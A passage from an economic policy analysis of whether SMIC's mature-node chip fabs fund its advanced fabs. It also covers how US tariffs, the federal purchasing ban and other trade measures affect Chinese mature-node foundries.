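The advanced manufacturer is SMIC South in Shanghai, which according to TrendForce runs SMIC's processes at 14nm and below. SMIC owns less of it than of any of its other large fab companies:

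| Fab company | Main business | SMIC's stake, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC South | Advanced, Shanghai | 40% |
| SMIC North | Established mature fab, Beijing | 51% |
| SMBC | New mature fab, Beijing | 54% |
| SMIC Shenzhen | Mature, including a new fab | 55% |
| SMOC | New mature fab, Lingang | 70% |
| SMTC | New mature fab, Xiqing | 100% |

State investors own most of the rest, so they have put up a larger share of the equity for advanced chips than for mature ones. But they helped start the mature fabs too. When SMIC set up a $5 billion company in Beijing in 2020, it promised $2.55 billion, and the second Big Fund and an investment company owned by a Beijing district promised $2.45 billion in nearly equal parts, according to SMM's *SMIC Holdings, National Integrated Circuit Fund II and Yizhuang State Investment jointly* (2020).

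In December 2025, SMIC South's owners agreed to put in another $7.8 billion. SMIC's filing gives each owner's stake before and after the deal, which is enough to work out who is paying:

- SMIC supplies about 47% of the new registered capital.
- A third Big Fund, which had no stake in SMIC South before, supplies about 24%.
- Shanghai investment funds and companies supply about 29%.

If all the investors pay the same price per share, SMIC's contribution is about $3.7 billion, more than its operating cash flow in every year from 2021 to 2025 except 2022. The deal is the most direct way that income from mature chips could reach an advanced fab. But SMIC can also use loans, savings and money from selling new shares, so the deal doesn't show that income from mature chips is funding its contribution.

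Part of the profit that SMIC might spend on advanced machines comes from state support. Government funding made up $402 million of SMIC's $474 million operating profit in 2024, and $473 million of $1,110 million in 2025. Tax breaks also helped, and SMIC's tax bill in 2025 was 8% of its pre-tax profit, compared with a standard rate of 25%.

Local governments are still adding money. Shanghai's third chip fund raised its capital from about 500 million yuan to 6 billion yuan in early 2026, according to TrendForce's *Shanghai IC Fund III Reportedly Expands 11-Fold to RMB 6B* (2026).

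### Where the money from older fabs went

Much of the cash from SMIC's older fabs probably paid for newer mature fabs. Between the end of 2020 and the third quarter of 2026, SMIC's capacity grew by about 596,000 200mm-equivalent wafers a month. If all 60,000 of its advanced 300mm wafers a month were part of that growth, they would account for 135,000 of the increase. The other 461,000, equivalent to about 205,000 300mm wafers, would be mature by this rough estimate.

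Equipment for 28nm chips costs about $100 million for every 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity, so this mature expansion would have cost roughly $20 billion. SMIC's operations brought in $22.5 billion over the same period, including any earnings from advanced chips. On these figures, little or no money from mature chips was left for advanced fabs after covering the mature expansion.

The estimate could be several billion dollars too high, because equipment for older chips such as 90nm costs less. But it seems roughly right, since adding $9.6 billion for the advanced lines gives $30 billion, and SMIC's actual capital spending of $38.5 billion also covered buildings and machines not yet in use.

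Part-ownership also makes it harder to move profits between fabs. Until 2026, state investors owned 49% of SMIC North, so almost half of any dividend it paid would have gone to them. The five part-owned fab companies paid their outside shareholders no dividends in 2024 or 2025. Dividends normally go to all owners in proportion to their stakes, so SMIC presumably received none either. It could still have moved cash between its companies through loans.

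SMIC has bought the outside investors' 49% of SMIC North with new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan ($5.8 billion). Analysts cited by TrendForce say that full control will let SMIC use SMIC North's strong cash flow to cover shortfalls while it builds new fabs. The two new fabs they name, SMIC Beijing and SMIC Oriental, are the mature-node projects in Beijing and Lingang. The extra profit is also modest, since 49% of SMIC North's 2024 profit was about $115 million, little more than 1% of what SMIC spent on plant and equipment that year.

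The purchase could also help advanced chipmaking by letting the state reinvest the proceeds from a successful mature fab in advanced ones, without the money appearing in SMIC's cash flow. The first Big Fund owned 32% of SMIC North and has swapped that stake for SMIC shares, which are much easier to sell. According to Caixin Global, the broker Minsheng Securities said the fund had passed the normal date for recovering its investments and needed to withdraw the money and use it again. But the third Big Fund's stake in SMIC South suggests that the government didn't wait for the first fund to get its money back.

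### Hua Hong, Nexchip and CanSemi

Companies other than SMIC account for a large part of China's mature-node expansion, and their profits can't directly pay for SMIC's advanced lines. The state could in principle collect taxes or dividends from them and invest the money in SMIC, but that only matters if the state is short of money for advanced chips.

Hua Hong is the only one of these companies whose mature business is close to an advanced fab. Its president, Bai Peng, credited AI demand for record revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). But Fab 6, which is preparing to make 7nm chips, appears to belong to the parent group, while most of the mature fabs belong to the listed company. The mature fabs' profits can reach Fab 6 if the listed company buys something from its parent or pays a dividend, though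 part of any dividend would go to other shareholders. State investors also took 49% of Hua Hong's second Wuxi fab, which creates the same problem SMIC North had.

Nexchip's cash flow and profit moved in opposite directions in the first half of 2026. Revenue rose 12% to 5.77 billion yuan, but the profit belonging to its shareholders fell 26% to 245 million yuan. Operating cash flow rose 64% to 2.80 billion yuan, according to Nexchip's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). However, Nexchip has no advanced fab to spend the cash on, and it plans to build a large new fab for 40nm and 28nm chips.

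CanSemi, a foundry in Guangzhou, is in a much weaker position. *CanSemi IPO exposes strains in China's mature-node chip push* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew from 1.04 billion yuan in 2023 to 2.58 billion yuan in 2025. But it lost 1.92 billion yuan in 2023, nearly twice its revenue that year, and it remained unprofitable as its fabs filled up. Its gross margins have been negative, meaning its chips cost more to make than customers paid for them. Some of that cost is depreciation, so CanSemi might still take in more cash than it spends from day to day. But it needs more capital, so it plans to sell shares on ChiNext, a Shenzhen stock market for growing companies.

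Judging by these companies, a mature-node fab's ability to fund other projects seems to depend heavily on its age. An established fab with paid-off machines, like SMIC North, can provide money for them. A young fab like CanSemi needs money from elsewhere for years, and China has built many fabs since 2020.

### Competition for capital and engineers

SMIC might have more advanced capacity today if it had built fewer mature fabs. It may have spent roughly $20 billion on mature-node equipment, about twice the estimated cost of all its 7nm equipment.

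But SMIC doesn't seem to be short of money. At the end of September 2026 it had $13.4 billion in cash and deposits and $14.9 billion of debt, according to 凤凰网财经. Its net debt was only 3.9% of its equity, so it could probably borrow much more. Some of the cash may be tied up in part-owned fabs or already promised to equipment suppliers. Still, with that much cash and the state as a partner, SMIC would presumably have bought more advanced equipment if money were all it needed. Limits on imports, poor yields and a lack of experienced staff are more likely obstacles.

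This also weakens the case that mature-node profits pay for advanced fabs. If SMIC's 7nm output isn't limited by money, another billion dollars from mature chips would add little to it.

Competition for state money is probably limited too. Guangzhou and Hefei support foundries partly to bring jobs and industry to their own cities, and wouldn't necessarily have given the same money to a fab in Shanghai. The national funds have to choose between mature and advanced projects, but the third Big Fund's investment in SMIC South shows they can fund advanced chips while the mature expansion continues.

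Engineers may be harder to find than money. SMIC warns investors of a large shortage of skilled technical staff in the chip industry. The company had 2,403 research and development staff at the end of 2025, only 73 more than a year before. In 2020, Liang Mong-song credited a team of more than 2,000 engineers with taking SMIC from 28nm to 7nm. A similar number of staff now have to improve the advanced processes and develop new versions of the mature ones.

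SMIC's annual report lists seven research projects, all for mature chips, including a 28nm process for car controllers and several projects for power chips and display drivers. SMIC presumably keeps its advanced projects out of the report, so the list doesn't show how it divides its engineers between mature and advanced work. Its research spending rose by 21% between 2021 and 2025 while its capital spending doubled, which suggests that much more of the added spending went into building fabs than into developing processes.

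New mature-node fabs probably take some experienced staff away from 7nm work at first, then supply trained staff a few years later. That supply could matter because nearly 1,000 of SMIC's research staff are under 30. Researchers would need to know where SMIC's engineers worked before and after each new fab opened to measure the net effect.

### AI demand for mature chips

In 2026, AI also became a source of income for mature fabs, which make power-management chips and controllers for AI servers. Foundries can also use mature processes to make the slice of silicon that often sits under an AI processor and connects it to its memory. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said demand for AI-related chips like these grew faster than expected in the third quarter. According to Ma, this demand pushed SMIC's revenue above the company's forecast.

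SMIC's sales by product type fit that account, though they don't prove it. 凤凰网财经 estimates that sales of wafers for industry and cars more than doubled from a year earlier to about $590 million, and that those for computers and tablets rose by around 60%. Sales for smartphones fell by about 10%. SMIC doesn't say which of these categories includes chips for AI servers.

Money may therefore be flowing from AI to mature chips as much as the other way. When Chinese companies buy servers for data centres, part of the money goes to mature fabs, which can then expand without help from SMIC's advanced lines or the state. If SMIC then spends some of its mature-node income on 7nm equipment, AI spending is indirectly funding the production of AI processors.

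Advanced chips could also be supporting mature fabs more directly. SMIC's gross margin rose from 22.0% to 29.9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Fuller mature fabs and higher prices could explain that, but so could larger sales of 7nm chips to customers who can't buy them elsewhere. The government may be holding down 7nm prices, though. In late 2025, TrendForce cited a Wall Street Journal report that the authorities were rationing SMIC's limited output and directing it to Huawei, which may prevent SMIC from charging as much as its customers would pay.

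Sales of the two kinds of chip are also linked. A Chinese company can't build an AI server without a processor, so a shortage of 7nm chips limits how many power chips and controllers the company needs. If SMIC makes more 7nm chips, it could sell more mature ones too. Zhao expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. If that forecast is right, SMIC's mature fabs could soon bring in more cash than their own expansion uses. They don't appear to have done so over the previous five years.

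## Tariffs and other trade measures against Chinese mature-node chips

Tariffs and purchasing bans limit who buys chips from Chinese foundries, which also face export controls on the machines they can buy. A foundry that lost enough customers would have less production to learn from and less money to invest. By early December 2026 the United States had announced several tariffs and bans, but the main one in force against Chinese mature-node chips was a tariff dating from 2018.

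### The Section 301 case

On 23 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation of Chinese chips under Section 301, the law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. USTR said it would look first at mature-node chips, including those inside cars, medical devices, aircraft, telecoms equipment, power grids and weapons. It also planned to examine silicon carbide wafers, which chipmakers use for some power chips. China declined consultations. USTR received 26 comments and held a public hearing in March 2025.

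A year to the day after the case opened, the Trump administration's trade representative ruled against China. USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) gives three main reasons for calling China's policy unreasonable:

- The Chinese state and the Communist Party steer companies' decisions and give chipmakers advantages they could not get in a market, such as public money, protected customers and technology taken from foreign companies.
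- China sets out to displace foreign companies whatever the state of the market. In 25 years it has issued more than 100 plans for the chip industry, with over 170 numerical targets. The last market-share goals it published were 80% of sales at home and 56% abroad.
- Dependence on Chinese supply gives China a means of coercion. It has already restricted exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which the chip industry needs.

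The law also requires harm to US commerce. USTR pointed to lost sales, weak investment in American chipmaking and the risks to buyers of depending on one country, but did not quantify any of them. China's plans and targets are good evidence of what Beijing wants, but weaker evidence of damage already done, because China has missed many of its chip targets.

USTR then imposed an additional tariff on Chinese semiconductors and set it at 0% until 23 June 2027. It must announce the new rate at least 30 days before that date. The tariff covers 18 customs categories, which include diodes, transistors, sensors, integrated circuits, very pure silicon and doped wafers. Customs officials sort integrated circuits by function, such as processors, memories and amplifiers, and not by node, so the tariff applies to Chinese chips of every kind even though the case began with mature ones.

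The same 18 categories already carry a 50% tariff. *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?*, a briefing by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, traces it to a separate investigation, opened in 2017, into how China obtains foreign technology. The first Trump administration imposed a 25% tariff on chips in August 2018, and the Biden administration doubled the rate, effective January 2025.

With a 50% tariff, a Chinese chip's price before duty has to be a third lower than a duty-free rival's for an American importer to pay the same for both (1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.67). If USTR added another 50 percentage points in 2027, the Chinese chip's price before duty would have to be half the rival's.

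The 0% rate came from the trade truce the two governments reached in the autumn of 2025. Sriram of Reuters reported that Washington wanted to calm relations while China was restricting exports of rare earth metals. Sheppard Mullin adds that an unannounced rate gives the president something to bargain with. But it also makes planning harder for American companies, which know when the tariff will rise but not by how much. A carmaker needs far longer than 30 days to test a substitute chip.

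### Court rulings and trade talks in 2026

In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. Some of those tariffs had applied to Chinese chips on top of the 50% tariff. The 50% tariff survived because it rests on Section 301. The administration then turned to Section 301 to replace the tariffs it had lost, as Orrick's *U.S. Government Moves Toward Far-Reaching Section 301 Tariffs* (2026) explains.

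The first replacement tariff, which penalises 60 trading partners for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour, took effect on 24 July, according to TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026). The proposed rate for China was 12.5%, with an exemption for goods that already face national-security tariffs. Orrick gives semiconductors as an example of exempt goods, but the national-security tariff covers only a few advanced chips. On a strict reading, the extra 12.5% could therefore apply to Chinese mature chips, which would bring their total tariff to 62.5%.

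In October USTR decided to keep tariffs from Trump's first term on about $50 billion of Chinese goods, according to Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension*. The chip tariff is almost certainly among them, because the original 25% tariff on chips took effect on the same day in August 2018 as the second part of that $50 billion list.

The other replacement is still a proposal. On 25 November, a week after Trump met Xi Jinping, USTR (2026) ruled that 14 economies had harmed US commerce through excess manufacturing capacity. China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) lists semiconductors among the sectors where USTR thinks China does the most damage. Most Chinese goods would face tariffs of up to 20%, a second group up to 10% and a third group none, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity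 Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). The public can comment until 5 January 2027, and hearings open on 25 January.

This proposal would do little to move orders from Chinese foundries to their competitors, because USTR also wants tariffs of 15% on Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The tariff on China would be at most five percentage points higher than those on its main rivals. South Korea might even face a higher tariff than China. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, reports a possible 25% tariff on Korean goods, partly because two Korean companies sell over 70% of the world's DRAM.

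Stan (2026) reports in *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* that China called overcapacity "a false issue". In *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, an analysis for CSIS, Gundermann (2026) argues that the proposed tariffs would set back American efforts to reduce excess capacity. That seems right, at least for chips, because the US would be taxing imports from the countries whose help it needs most.

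Both governments have extended the truce by two months. China will keep a 24% tariff on American goods suspended but still charges 10%, according to DIGITIMES's *China extends 24% US tariff suspension* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that the United States will keep its "Affiliates Rule" suspended until 10 January 2027.

The Affiliates Rule, an export control, could affect mature fabs more than any of these tariffs. It would extend Entity List restrictions to companies that are at least half owned by listed ones. SMIC is on the list, and it owns more than half of each company behind its new fabs in Beijing, Lingang and Xiqing. If the rule took effect, suppliers would need licences to sell controlled American equipment to those fabs, which they can now do freely. American negotiators have been offering to delay the rule in return for rare earths.

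### National-security tariffs under Section 232

Section 232 lets the president restrict imports from any country if they threaten national security. The Commerce Department found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs, according to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The 25% tariff that followed in January 2026 applies only to certain advanced computing chips and exempts those for American data centres, research, startups, consumer products, factories, repairs and public agencies.

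The US semiconductor tariff covers only chips within set ranges of performance and memory bandwidth (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Chinese power chips and display drivers fall far outside those ranges. Even the AI industry has mostly avoided the tariff. Importers brought about $143 billion of computers into the country in the first half of 2026 without paying it in any significant amount (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*).

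A second phase could be much broader. The January proclamation raised the possibility of significant tariffs on all semiconductors, chipmaking equipment and products made from them, with relief for companies that invest in American production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in September that this was still the plan. Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026) cites a Politico report that officials were considering tariffs on laptops, game consoles and servers, as well as separate rates and quotas for each country. Lee reports that in early December Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry, on companies that don't build in the United States. The administration has not published rates for a second phase.

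If the second phase covers mature chips, the relief scheme would probably favour companies such as Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries, which have American fabs. Chinese foundries have none and would struggle to get permission to build any. But several Taiwanese foundries that make mature chips have no American fabs either, so American buyers would pay more for some of the most obvious substitutes for Chinese chips.

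A related tariff already raises costs for American chipmakers. Since 4 December 2026, the United States has charged at least 15% on polysilicon products, including doped wafers, from most countries, according to Newsroom America. Fabs buy wafers, so this tariff burdens a mature-node fab in Texas more than one in Shanghai.

### The ban on federal purchases

Congress used section 5949 of the defence act for the 2023 financial year to ban federal agencies from buying products or services that contain chips from SMIC or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban takes effect on 23 December 2027. Officials published a draft of the detailed rule in February 2026 and took comments until 20 April, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

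National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips* notes that the draft covers off-the-shelf products and even the smallest purchases. An agency buying a single keyboard would have to choose one without an SMIC chip. The ban wouldn't stop a contractor from using a keyboard with an SMIC chip in its own office, and it has limited exceptions.

The law names three companies, and Hua Hong and Nexchip are not among them. A supplier could therefore comply by moving its order from SMIC to another Chinese foundry. SMIC would lose some sales, but China's mature-node production would not change. However, Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* notes that officials may add companies later, and the law lets them include any they judge to be controlled by a country of concern.

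### Europe's inquiry and China's own trade case

In 2024, the European Commission began surveying European companies about how much they relied on Chinese mature chips. Hutcheson calls the survey a probe, but it was far short of a trade case. To charge anti-dumping duties, the Commission would have to show that Chinese companies were selling chips in Europe for less than their normal value and that this was injuring European chipmakers. That would be harder to show in 2026, with mature fabs full and prices rising, than in 2024. The survey does not appear to have led to any tariff.

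European chipmakers also have mixed interests, because they compete with Chinese companies but sell a great deal in China and sometimes manufacture there. STMicroelectronics, for example, arranged for Hua Hong to make some of its 40nm microcontrollers for Chinese customers. If a European tariff provoked Chinese retaliation, such a company could lose more than it gained.

China has also used trade law on mature chips. In September 2025 its commerce ministry opened an anti-dumping investigation of American analogue chips made at 40nm and above, a market in which Texas Instruments and Analog Devices are major suppliers. Two months later, the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of the truce. If the truce lapses, Beijing could easily open a similar case.

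A Chinese duty on American chips would probably do more to increase Chinese mature-node production than American tariffs do to reduce it. China buys far more chips than its foundries sell to American customers, and the duty would shift some of its orders from American suppliers to SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip. Those foundries would then have more work and more reason to buy equipment.

### Chips that arrive inside other goods

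Many of the Chinese chips that Americans buy enter the country inside products such as phone chargers, toys and car parts. The tariff on chips doesn't apply to these products. According to Sheppard Mullin, the additional tariff in 2027 won't apply to them either, unless the government changes its terms.

Suppose a washing machine sells for $500 and contains $4 of Chinese chips. A factory in Ohio that imports the chips pays a $2 tariff on the chips in each machine. A factory in Mexico or Vietnam can buy the same chips and ship the finished machine to the United States without paying the chip tariff. The machine may be subject to other duties, but those don't depend on where its chips were made. The chip tariff therefore slightly favours foreign assembly, and recorded imports of Chinese chips could fall even if Americans kept buying just as many inside finished products.

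Even companies that want to trace their chips find it difficult. A chip usually carries the name of its designer, which may be American or European, rather than the name of the foundry that made it. The designer may use two foundries for the same part. The chip then passes through a distributor, a circuit-board assembler and perhaps a module maker before it reaches the brand that sells the product. In a 2024 US Commerce Department survey, about two-thirds of the products that used chips contained Chinese ones, and about half of the companies didn't know where their chips came from.

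For customs purposes, US officials have generally treated a chip as a product of the country where it was packaged, meaning sealed in a protective case and connected to its pins. If SMIC makes a wafer in Shanghai and a company in Malaysia cuts it up and packages the chips, they can enter the United States as Malaysian. In April 2025, by contrast, China's main chip industry association told importers to declare the country where the wafer was made, so China counts a chip made in Texas as American wherever it is packaged.

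A government could try to charge a tariff on the value of the chips inside finished goods. The United States already does something similar for products made with steel and aluminium, and Sheppard Mullin suggests that a Section 232 tariff on chips could work the same way. A ban on government purchases also covers those chips, because it applies to the whole product.

| | Tariff on chips | Tariff on chip content | Ban on government purchases |
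|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips imported separately | Covered | Covered | Covered only if they go into goods for the government |
| Chinese chips inside finished goods | Missed | Covered | Covered in goods for the government |
| What the importer or seller has to find out | Where the chips come from | Where every Chinese chip comes from and what it is worth | Whether any chip comes from a banned company |
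| Cost for the $500 washing machine | $2, or nothing if assembled abroad | $2, plus the cost of tracing | Loss of the sale |

*Both tariffs are 50% of the value of the Chinese chips.*

The weakness of a content tariff is that documenting the chips may cost more than the tariff itself. If it costs $3 to document the $4 of chips in a washing machine, the importer spends more on paperwork than on the $2 tariff. Officials could instead assume that some share of every product's value is Chinese chips unless the importer proves otherwise. With an assumed share of 2%, the washing machine would owe $5, which would give its importer a reason to show that it owed only $2. The assumption would also overcharge companies that use no Chinese chips but can't prove it.

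A purchasing ban puts much more pressure on each seller. Suppose a company sells a million routers a year, each with a $1 SMIC chip that would cost $1.30 from another foundry. Replacing the chip in every router would cost $300,000 a year, plus a redesign. If the company sells 50,000 of the routers to federal agencies at a profit of $20 each, keeping the SMIC chip would put $1 million a year at risk. It would probably replace the chip, perhaps in all its routers to avoid making two versions. If it sold only 10,000 to the government, it would risk $200,000 in profit and might give up those sales instead.

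The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* also says that some suppliers may have to redesign products. The ban's effect will therefore depend heavily on how many companies choose to redesign everything they sell, which nobody can know before late 2027. Enforcement will also matter, because a seller that doesn't know which foundry made its chips could break the rule without realising it.

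### How much SMIC could lose

The most SMIC could lose directly is roughly its sales to American customers. According to Ma, these made up 7.8% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $249 million of $3.19 billion.

SMIC classifies sales by the country where the customer is headquartered, so these sales are not the same as exports to the United States. An American company may have SMIC make a chip it designed, then sell it to a phone maker in Shenzhen without the chip ever entering the United States. If a Chinese company puts an SMIC chip into a vacuum cleaner that is sold in Chicago, SMIC counts its sale of the chip as Chinese. The $249 million is therefore the most SMIC could lose if every American customer left, but it excludes what SMIC could lose if Americans stopped buying Chinese goods that contain its chips.

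China's export statistics are no better as a guide. Ma reports that China exported $341 billion of integrated circuits in the first ten months of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. SMIC's revenue for the first nine months was $8.7 billion. Most of these exports must therefore come from other sources, such as memory makers (including foreign-owned ones) and factories that package chips made elsewhere.

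If all of SMIC's American customers left and nobody replaced them, its fabs would run at about 90% of capacity instead of 97%, assuming those customers pay average prices. SMIC would lose between $74 million and $249 million of cash a quarter. The lower figure is its gross margin of 29.9% on those sales. It is too low because it treats all the costs of making the chips as savings, but SMIC has already paid for the machines and would keep most of the staff. Even the higher figure is about a fifth of the cash SMIC's operations generated in the quarter, and less than 2% of its cash and deposits.

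SMIC would probably replace much of this business. Its revenue from Chinese customers rose by 7%, or about $190 million, between the second and third quarters. That increase was equal to about three-quarters of its sales to American companies. Ma reports that SMIC was already moving capacity to Chinese customers because their demand was growing faster. A tariff would hurt SMIC more in a slump, when empty production lines would be harder to fill.

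SMIC's indirect exposure could be larger. Customs records don't show which chips are inside a product, but if, for illustration, 15% of what SMIC makes for Chinese customers ended up in goods sold in the United States, that would be about another $430 million a quarter. Together with sales to American customers, it would make up about a fifth of SMIC's revenue. Losing that much revenue would matter to SMIC, but the existing tariff on chips can't cause such a loss.

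### Effects on the four kinds of help

None of these measures applies directly to the ways in which mature fabs could help advanced ones. They could work only by reducing orders.

| Measure | Production volume | Equipment purchases | Toolmakers' practice | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% tariff on chips, in force | Slightly lower | Hardly any effect | Hardly any effect | Slightly less |
| Additional tariff, from June 2027 | Slightly lower, depending on the rate | Hardly any effect | Hardly any effect | Slightly less |
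| Broad Section 232 tariff, including chip content | Could be noticeably lower | Fewer new mature lines if demand is weak | Fewer new lines to test machines on | Could be noticeably less |
| Federal purchasing ban, from December 2027 | Lower at SMIC, perhaps higher at other Chinese foundries | Hardly any effect | Hardly any effect | Slightly less for SMIC |
| Chinese duty on American analogue chips, if revived | Higher | More new lines | More trials | More |

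*These are judgements, and they assume that demand inside China stays strong. Europe has no comparable measure in force.*

The learning curve suggests that the lost production would matter little. If the isolated foundry in the earlier example had made 7.8% fewer wafers at older nodes, each of its advanced wafers would cost only about 2% more. Even that is probably too high, since the formula seems to overstate how much making the oldest kinds of chip lowers the cost of advanced wafers.

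Fewer orders could help advanced production in the short run. A foundry that lost orders for 10,000 28nm wafers a month would free enough scanner time to make about 4,500 wafers a month at 7nm. It would also have spare engineers and time to test Chinese machines. This gain would probably be small, because SMIC's 7nm output doesn't seem to be limited mainly by scanners, but it would be the opposite of what supporters of the tariffs want.

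Over several years, weaker demand should reduce the number of new mature fabs, and therefore the amount of imported equipment China accumulates. But tariffs are slow and uncertain when the Chinese state is willing to pay for fabs that don't make commercial sense. A limit on equipment sales, such as the one in the MATCH Act, would be more direct.

Trade measures could reduce cash faster than they reduce equipment or skill, but the loss would slow advanced chipmaking only if the state and SMIC's lenders could not cover it. SMIC kept raising its capital spending through the 2023 slump, which hurt it more than losing every American customer would.

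### Protecting other producers

The best argument for these measures is that Western countries may want to keep their own mature fabs in business and avoid depending on China for parts that every car and power station needs. Measures that achieve this could be worth having even if they don't slow China's advanced chipmaking at all.

Companies such as Tower, SkyWater and GlobalFoundries depend on the nodes where China is expanding fastest. Hutcheson reported that they had all felt price pressure at 28nm and above. Conditions have improved since, but Chinese companies are still expanding, and the next slump could close fabs that would never reopen. A tariff that is ready to take effect could give Western chipmakers some protection in that slump.

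The tariff could also persuade American chipmakers to invest before it takes effect, but only if they trusted it to last. A fab takes years to build and longer to pay for itself. A company deciding today cannot know what the tariff will be in July 2027, or whether a president will drop it a few months later in exchange for rare earths. The purchasing ban is more dependable because Congress wrote it into law with a fixed date, though federal agencies buy only a small part of what American companies make.

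The Nexperia dispute supports the supply-security argument. In October 2025, China blocked exports from the Chinese packaging plant of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, after the Dutch government took control of the company. Nexperia's diodes and transistors often cost only a few cents, but few buyers could find replacements quickly. Within weeks, carmakers were warning of shutdowns, and Honda cut production in North America.

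That episode is a stronger argument for having a second supplier than for tariffs on Chinese foundries. Nexperia made many of the affected wafers in Europe and only packaged them in China, so a carmaker that had avoided SMIC and Hua Hong entirely would still have run short. Stockpiles and contracts with suppliers in other countries would have helped more, and a government could require or subsidise both without taxing chips.

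### Higher costs with little effect on Chinese learning

Critics reply that American buyers pay for the tariffs while Chinese foundries are largely unaffected. That criticism is strongest when the market is tight, as it was in 2026. Foreign foundries are short of mature capacity and some are closing 200mm lines, so a buyer who leaves a Chinese foundry has to bid against others for scarce wafers. Prices rise, and the buyer may not get the chips any sooner than without the tariff.

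*US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who expect broad chip tariffs to raise costs and distort investment without bringing much production to the United States. The analysts have an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Hutcheson, who thinks Chinese subsidies do real damage, also expects attempts to block or tax China's foundries to fail.

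In June 2026 a technology industry association calculated that extending the 25% tariff to data centres would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs, according to Stan. Most of that would come from expensive AI processors. A tariff on mature chips alone would cost far less, because they are a small part of the price of most products. Tracing chips, redesigning products and waiting for customers to approve the changes would probably cost more than the tariff itself.

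American measures can also work against each other. SK hynix's subsidiary Solidigm had planned to spend about $45 billion on two memory fabs in New York, and expected flash memory sales from its Chinese factory to help pay for them. Lee reports that Solidigm dropped the plan after Washington failed to approve more American equipment for that factory. This case involved memory chips and an export control rather than mature logic chips and a tariff, but foreign chipmakers with fabs in China are among the companies Washington is trying to attract, and pressure on their Chinese business can leave them with less money for American fabs.

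As Ebrahimi argued, Western chipmakers lose sales mainly when Chinese customers switch to Chinese foundries. American tariffs do not make those customers any more likely to buy from Texas Instruments or Infineon. If the tariffs lead Beijing to favour domestic chips more strongly, Western companies could lose more orders in China than they gain at home, and Chinese mature-node fabs would gain experience from the extra production.
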